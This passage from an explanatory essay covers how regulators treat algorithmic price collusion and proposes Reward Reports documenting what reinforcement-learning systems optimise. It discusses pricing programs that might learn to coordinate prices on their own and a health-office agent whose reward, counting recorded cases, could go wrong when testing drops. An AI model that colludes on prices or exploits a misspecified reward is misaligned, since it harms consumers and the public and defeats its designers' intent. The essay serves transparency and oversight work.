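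Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department took a similar view in a September speech, according to the *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster. He told companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' confidential information. He also pointed out that the hotel guests needed only a plausible claim at this stage, whereas the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. Courts thus already ask for more evidence as the consequences become more serious, from making a company hand over documents to sending its managers to prison.

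### How far the authorities followed the sceptics

Den Boer and colleagues advise agencies to worry mainly about deliberate collusion for now, and in the 2022 version of their paper they saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The US cases are largely consistent with this advice, because the plaintiffs allege that people at competing firms knowingly joined a common scheme.

The CMA goes further by warning firms about programs that might learn to coordinate by themselves. This isn't necessarily a disagreement about the evidence. Den Boer and colleagues' objections weaken the Q-learning experiment as a reason for concern, but screening costs little, the CMA can stop it at any time, and it may also catch ordinary cartels. Their objections would be much harder to reconcile with the proposal by Calvano, Harrington and their co-authors to make some learned pricing rules unlawful. Neither the CMA's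 post nor these US cases adopt that proposal.

It is hard to tell how much the toy experiments influenced any of this. The CMA published a study of pricing algorithms in 2018, and the law against sharing confidential prices is much older than reinforcement learning. The experiments probably helped keep the authorities watching for autonomous collusion, but the authorities have brought their cases on other grounds.

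### Reward Reports

An authority that is monitoring prices or investigating an accident needs to know what a system's designers were trying to achieve. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and their co-authors proposed *Reward Reports* for this purpose. In a Reward Report, developers record what an RL system optimises, why they chose that goal and what they assumed about the setting. They keep updating the report after release because a system that is still learning can change its own behaviour and its setting.

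A Reward Report for the health office's agent, for example, might state that the reward counts recorded cases and that the designers assumed the number of tests would stay about the same. If testing then fell sharply, a reader could see which assumption had failed. A report on a pricing program could state how heavily the program discounts future profits, whether it keeps learning after release, and whether any of its data come from competitors. Knowing whether competitors supplied data would help an authority distinguish pooled data from independent learning, which outsiders couldn't do for the German petrol stations.

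A developer can still leave out whatever is embarrassing. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary transparency can be selective, and that lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. They would therefore require documentation by law, give regulators the unedited version, and let courts compare it with what similar developers had written. Even when the developer is honest, a Reward Report only records assumptions and doesn't test them. But developers can write one with little effort while they are building the system, and an investigator would find it much harder to reconstruct the same information years later.
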